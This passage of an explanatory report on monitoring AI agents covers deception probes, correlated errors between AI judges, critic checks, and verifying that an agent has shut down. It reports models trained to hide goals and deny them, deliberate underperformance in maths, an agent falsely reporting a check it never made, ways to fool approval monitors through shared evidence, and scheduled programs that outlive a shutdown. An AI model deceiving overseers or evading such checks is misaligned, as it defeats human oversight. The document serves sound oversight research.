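| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Testers still have to establish what the model believes and whether role-play counts |
| Take labels from the model's reasoning text | A written plan to deceive leaves little doubt | Unwritten deception gets the label "honest" |
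| Train a belief into a model | Testers know which belief they tried to instil | The training may fail, or may produce only a reflex |
| Study agents in realistic work | An agent's actions can contradict its words | Each action has more possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Testing whether it generalises requires the missing examples |

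Even with correct labels, a probe works only if deception leaves a consistent trace in the model's activations. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often uses a particular kind of attack. The program may have no component for that attack, because it finds each instance through a separate search of possible moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no common internal signal.

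Researchers have made more progress in reducing the number of examples a probe needs. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than the same number as positive ones, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. For spam, adding enough artificial positive examples to double the total helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding enough to multiply the total by ten or twenty made the probes worse. With only three positive examples, however, one wrong label affects a third of them, and the dishonest examples came from MASK.

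### Probes for knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try the first workaround in the table, which is to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They trained probes on most of a set of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain such a statement. Nearly all of the transcripts can be labelled from their text alone. For example, a model gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

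Researchers tested the probes on agents with a secret side task. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on a set of office and coding tasks, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, a probe's detection rate for steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a language model that read the same transcripts.

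These results may be optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold using the same episodes they tested on. False alarms also add up over a long task. If an honest agent takes 50 steps, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

They also examined cases where reading the transcript isn't enough to determine the label. They used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied its real goal in some transcripts and goals it didn't have in others. For five models, the probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. But comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%.

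For a model trained to do badly on mathematics on purpose, the probe reached only 63%. The researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal, in which case its denial was honest. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the result rose to 93%. Their explanation is plausible, but without independent evidence of what the model believed, there is no way to tell whether the probe failed or the label was wrong.

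A probe that detects knowing falsehoods could catch a ticket agent that writes "14:00, checked, no tickets" without having opened the page. It shouldn't respond to an agent that misread "limited availability, join the queue" as "no tickets", because that agent reported what it had concluded, even though its user would still miss the sale.

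## Using a second monitor to check the first

A probe that detects knowing falsehoods won't catch an agent that has misread a ticket page, but a second monitor that reads the page itself might. AgentGUI's manager and the model that could pause Operator are second monitors of this kind. A second monitor can also fail, so something may have to check it.

### The regress argument

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts him with Plato, who thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. Economists treat this partly as a problem of incentives. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when looking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw. But better incentives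 wouldn't help with an agent that waits for the wrong concert, because it isn't shirking.

Applied to detectors, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person should trust a detector only if something reliable has checked it.
2. Whatever checks the detector is itself a detector, because its job is to signal when the first one fails.
3. The chain of checks must therefore go on forever, run in a circle, or stop at a detector that nothing has checked.
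4. None of these gives anyone a reason to trust the first detector, so nobody should trust any detector.

This argument closely resembles what philosophers call the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces to the ancient sceptics. To know that a source's reports are true, a person must first know that the source is reliable, but to know that, they must first know that some of its reports are true.

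Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver named Roxanne shows the problem with a circular check. Whenever her fuel gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a correct reading. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable. But a gauge stuck at "full" would have passed the same test. She needs an independent check, such as a dipstick. A second monitor that reads only the ticket agent's log has the same flaw, because it compares the agent's verdicts with the agent's own account.

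Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises a similar circular problem in physics, described by the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed that his large aluminium bar was detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. Six other experiments found none. To tell whose detector worked, physicists had to know whether there were waves to detect, and for that they needed a working detector.

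Weber's critics tested their bars with electrostatic pulses, a kind of planted event, and persuaded him to do the same. The critics' detectors seemed at least as sensitive as Weber's. But another researcher objected that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole bar. The physicist Allan Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, replies that this case is not at all typical of experiments in physics. It also differs from ticket sales, where a fan can learn from the news or a friend that a sale took place.

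### Ways to stop the regress

One reply is that a checker can be simpler than what it checks. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that a program can confirm whether a process is still running even if it can't do that process's work. If each checker is simpler than the last, the chain can end at something with few ways to fail, such as a clock. This works only for narrow questions, such as whether a check is late. A clock can't show whether "join the queue" means tickets are on sale.

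Two monitors can also check each other. If each sends the other a heartbeat, a crash goes unnoticed only if both stop. Agreement between their verdicts is weaker evidence that they are working correctly. Alvin Goldman makes a similar point about eyesight. If it were randomly unreliable, people would notice because their beliefs would constantly conflict, but systematic errors need not produce any conflict. Similarly, two agents that make random slips will often disagree, while two that are both wrongly waiting for the Manchester concert will agree every time.

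A person can check the last monitor's work by opening the screenshots from a random sample of its checks, such as ten of the week's 336. If a tenth of all verdicts are wrong, they have a 65% chance of seeing at least one error. If only one verdict is wrong, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal common faults but unlikely to reveal one missed sale. The person may also overlook an error, but they know which concert they want to attend without using another detector.

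The argument also treats trust as all or nothing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent has the right condition, and a checker approves 90% of right conditions and 30% of wrong ones. After an approval, the chance that the condition is right is

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 92%

An unreliable checker can therefore still provide evidence, if it is more likely to approve a right condition than a wrong one. A sceptic can ask how anyone knows that it is. Wittgenstein answered that every inquiry takes some things for granted, just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay put. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this defence may show only that relying on our sources is practical, not that they are reliable. That is enough for someone deciding whether to check a website, though it leaves the philosophical question open.

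### When both monitors miss the same sale

Suppose an agent that watches for ticket sales misses 10% of them, and its user adds a second agent that also misses 10%. The user gets an alert if either agent reports a sale. If the agents' misses are independent, the user gets no alert for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of sales.

Now suppose that some misses have a common cause. For example, the venue might announce the sale in an image while both agents read only the page's text. Let p be each agent's miss rate, and let β be the share of its misses that come from causes affecting both. A common cause makes both agents miss with probability βp. Each agent also misses for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p. The probability that both miss is approximately

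βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 10% and β is 30%, this is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Sales that both agents miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

With β at 30%, adding a third agent exposed to the same common causes reduces the figure only from 3.5% to 3.0%. Halving β to 15% with two agents reduces it to 2.2%, so making the second agent different from the first helps more than adding a third of the same kind.

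The second agent also adds its own false alarms. The user could avoid most of these by asking for an alert only when both agents report a sale, but then a miss by either one would suppress the alert. In the 30% example, the overall miss rate would be 16.5%, higher than with one agent.

Two ticket agents could share at least three causes of misses:

- If they use the same model, both may decide that "limited availability, join the queue" doesn't count as on sale.
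- If they read the same page text, a stale copy or a login form defeats both.
- If the second agent copies the first one's condition, both wait for the wrong city.

Using a different model addresses only the first cause, and perhaps not fully. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and measured how far their errors coincided. They used a correlation, which is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. For ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, the average correlation ρ was 0.206. Their votes therefore carried about as much independent information as those of

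10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 judges

Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same mislabelled example.

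If two monitors each miss a share p of sales and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of sales that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 10% and ρ at 0.56, both miss about 6% of sales. Watching a web page is a different task from judging answers, so the 6% is only an illustration.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use another company's model as the second monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more when models shared a developer or base architecture, but Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations within and across companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, but did not establish whether the cause was literal reading, shared training or something else.

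In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked agents' work, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This seems more encouraging, but low overlap doesn't establish that the models err independently. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, two independent models with 10% error rates would overlap by about 5%, and the overlap in the 30% example above is 21%.

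Sharing evidence can matter as much as sharing a model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a study in which every reliable way to fool an approval monitor worked through a source of evidence that the monitor shared with the agent. The second ticket agent should therefore read the official seller's page instead of the venue's, and work from the user's original request instead of the first agent's condition. Even then, both agents could choose Manchester if the user forgot to mention Leeds.

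### Estimating what both monitors missed

When the target event occurs many times, two monitors can help estimate how many occurrences both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two agents look for complaints in a company's inbox for a month. The first finds 40 and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first also found. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 complaints.

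The second agent found 24 of the first agent's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all complaints, its 30 finds imply a total of 30 / 0.6 = 50. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Here that is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, so both agents missed an estimated four complaints. With numbers this small, anything from none to about nine would be plausible. Someone also has to remove false alarms before calculating the estimate. If four of the complaints that only the first agent reported were false alarms, the estimated total would fall to 36 × 30 / 24 = 45.

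The calculation assumes that the second agent is equally likely to find a complaint whether or not the first agent found it. If both find easy complaints and miss difficult ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and dividing by this larger overlap makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose the inbox also held ten complaints in scanned letters that neither agent could read. The agents' lists would not change, so the formula would still give 50, but the true total would be 60 and 14 would be missing from both lists.

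A small error in the estimated total can mean a large error in the estimated number missed. In the earlier example, two agents each missed 10% of sales, and 30% of their misses had a common cause. Out of 1,000 sales, they would together find about 965. The formula would estimate a total of 970, which is only 3% too low. But that would imply that five sales were missed by both agents, when the true number was 35.

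### How automated checkers work and fail

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to check an agent's work before accepting it. The study tested seven models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, and SWE-bench Verified, where they fix bugs in real software. In some designs, the agent checked its own work. In others, a cheaper model called the critic checked it in a fresh conversation and sent its findings back for repair.

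Without added checking, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the range of average changes, in percentage points.

| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent rechecks its work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
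| A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic added 13–25% to costs on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench. The designs that rejected the agent's work without naming a fault and told it to continue cost 48–76% more than running the agent with no check.

The critic has instructions to run the result, because reading the work and finding nothing wrong proves little. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern to find dates in lines that also contained an internet address. The pattern passed the agent's own tests. It failed when the critic tried a line with the date before the address, and the agent fixed it.

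Under the instructions, the critic must also avoid proxies and shared mistakes. A proxy is "a weaker check a wrong answer could also pass", such as confirming only that a program runs or, for the ticket agent, that the page loaded. A shared mistake occurs when the critic repeats the agent's own error, such as the ticket agent's choice of Manchester, so the critic has to work out the expected answer independently. If it can't run the decisive check, it must report the result as unverified.

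The best design eliminated only about a fifth of the failures on Terminal-Bench. Some of the remaining failures may come from faults that the critic found but the agent didn't repair. In one task, the critic correctly reported that a program's clean-up was incomplete, but the 45-minute limit expired before the agent could fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring the share of wrong results that a checker accepts, which would separate faults the checker missed from those the agent failed to repair.

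Adding more critics helped less than adding the first. In one design, a single critic raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 5.9 points, to 62.7%, and using four raised it by another 3.1 points. All four used the same model, so missing the same errors may explain part of the smaller gain.

It isn't clear how much of the agent's own account a critic should see. Of four critic designs, the one that gave the critic the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, had the largest gain on Terminal-Bench but the smallest on SWE-bench. The full record also made the critic 29–43% more expensive. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the agent's changes by default.

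AI checkers can be too lenient or too strict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that some accepted partial evidence as full success, while others added requirements that nobody had set. A lenient checker might accept a presale as the general sale, and a strict one might reject "book now" as evidence because the page lacks the words "on sale".

Zhang and colleagues' critic starts when the agent signals that it has finished. A monitoring agent that misses a sale never sends that signal, so its critic has to run on a schedule.

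### Confirming that a stop has taken effect

A second monitor can also check that an agent has stopped. Suppose the user buys tickets from a friend and cancels the watch. If the agent had already scheduled another program to buy tickets when the sale opened, that program could still buy two more.

In November 2026, Lu proposed addressing this problem with an independent verifier, intended for tests of advanced AI systems. After a shutdown, the verifier checks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agent's access permissions no longer work. Neither the agent nor the software that performed the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or records. In an emergency, the shutdown comes first and the verification afterwards.

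Stopping an agent can also trigger another program, which might be waiting for the agent's heartbeat to disappear so that it can launch a replacement. In Lu's design, the shutdown software disables any such program before stopping the agent. This requires a record of everything the agent has started or delegated. If a task is missing from that record, both the shutdown software and a verifier that relies on the record could miss it. Lu presents no experiments, so how often the verifier would miss something is not yet known.

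### Choosing a person or a simple program

A simple program is the better second monitor when someone can state the check exactly and the check has to run often. For example, it can confirm every half hour that the agent loaded the right address, that the page mentions Leeds, and that the next check is due. It applies the same test each time, whereas a person's attention might lapse or a language model might misjudge a phrase.

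A program can even catch sales that the agent misjudges. If it sends an alert whenever the Leeds entry changes, it will respond to "book now", "join the queue" and wording that nobody predicted. It will also send an alert when someone corrects a spelling mistake. These unwanted alerts are a small nuisance if the entry changes twice a month, but on a busy page the user would need an AI model to sort the changes.

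A person is the better checker when the answer depends on what they want, such as which city to choose or whether a presale counts. They should also make the decision before any purchase they couldn't reverse and whenever two monitors disagree. In the 30% example, the monitors would disagree on 13% of sales. These decisions are rare enough that fading attention matters less. The user in Leeds could read the condition once at the start and again after changing the request, and leave the half-hourly checks to the program.
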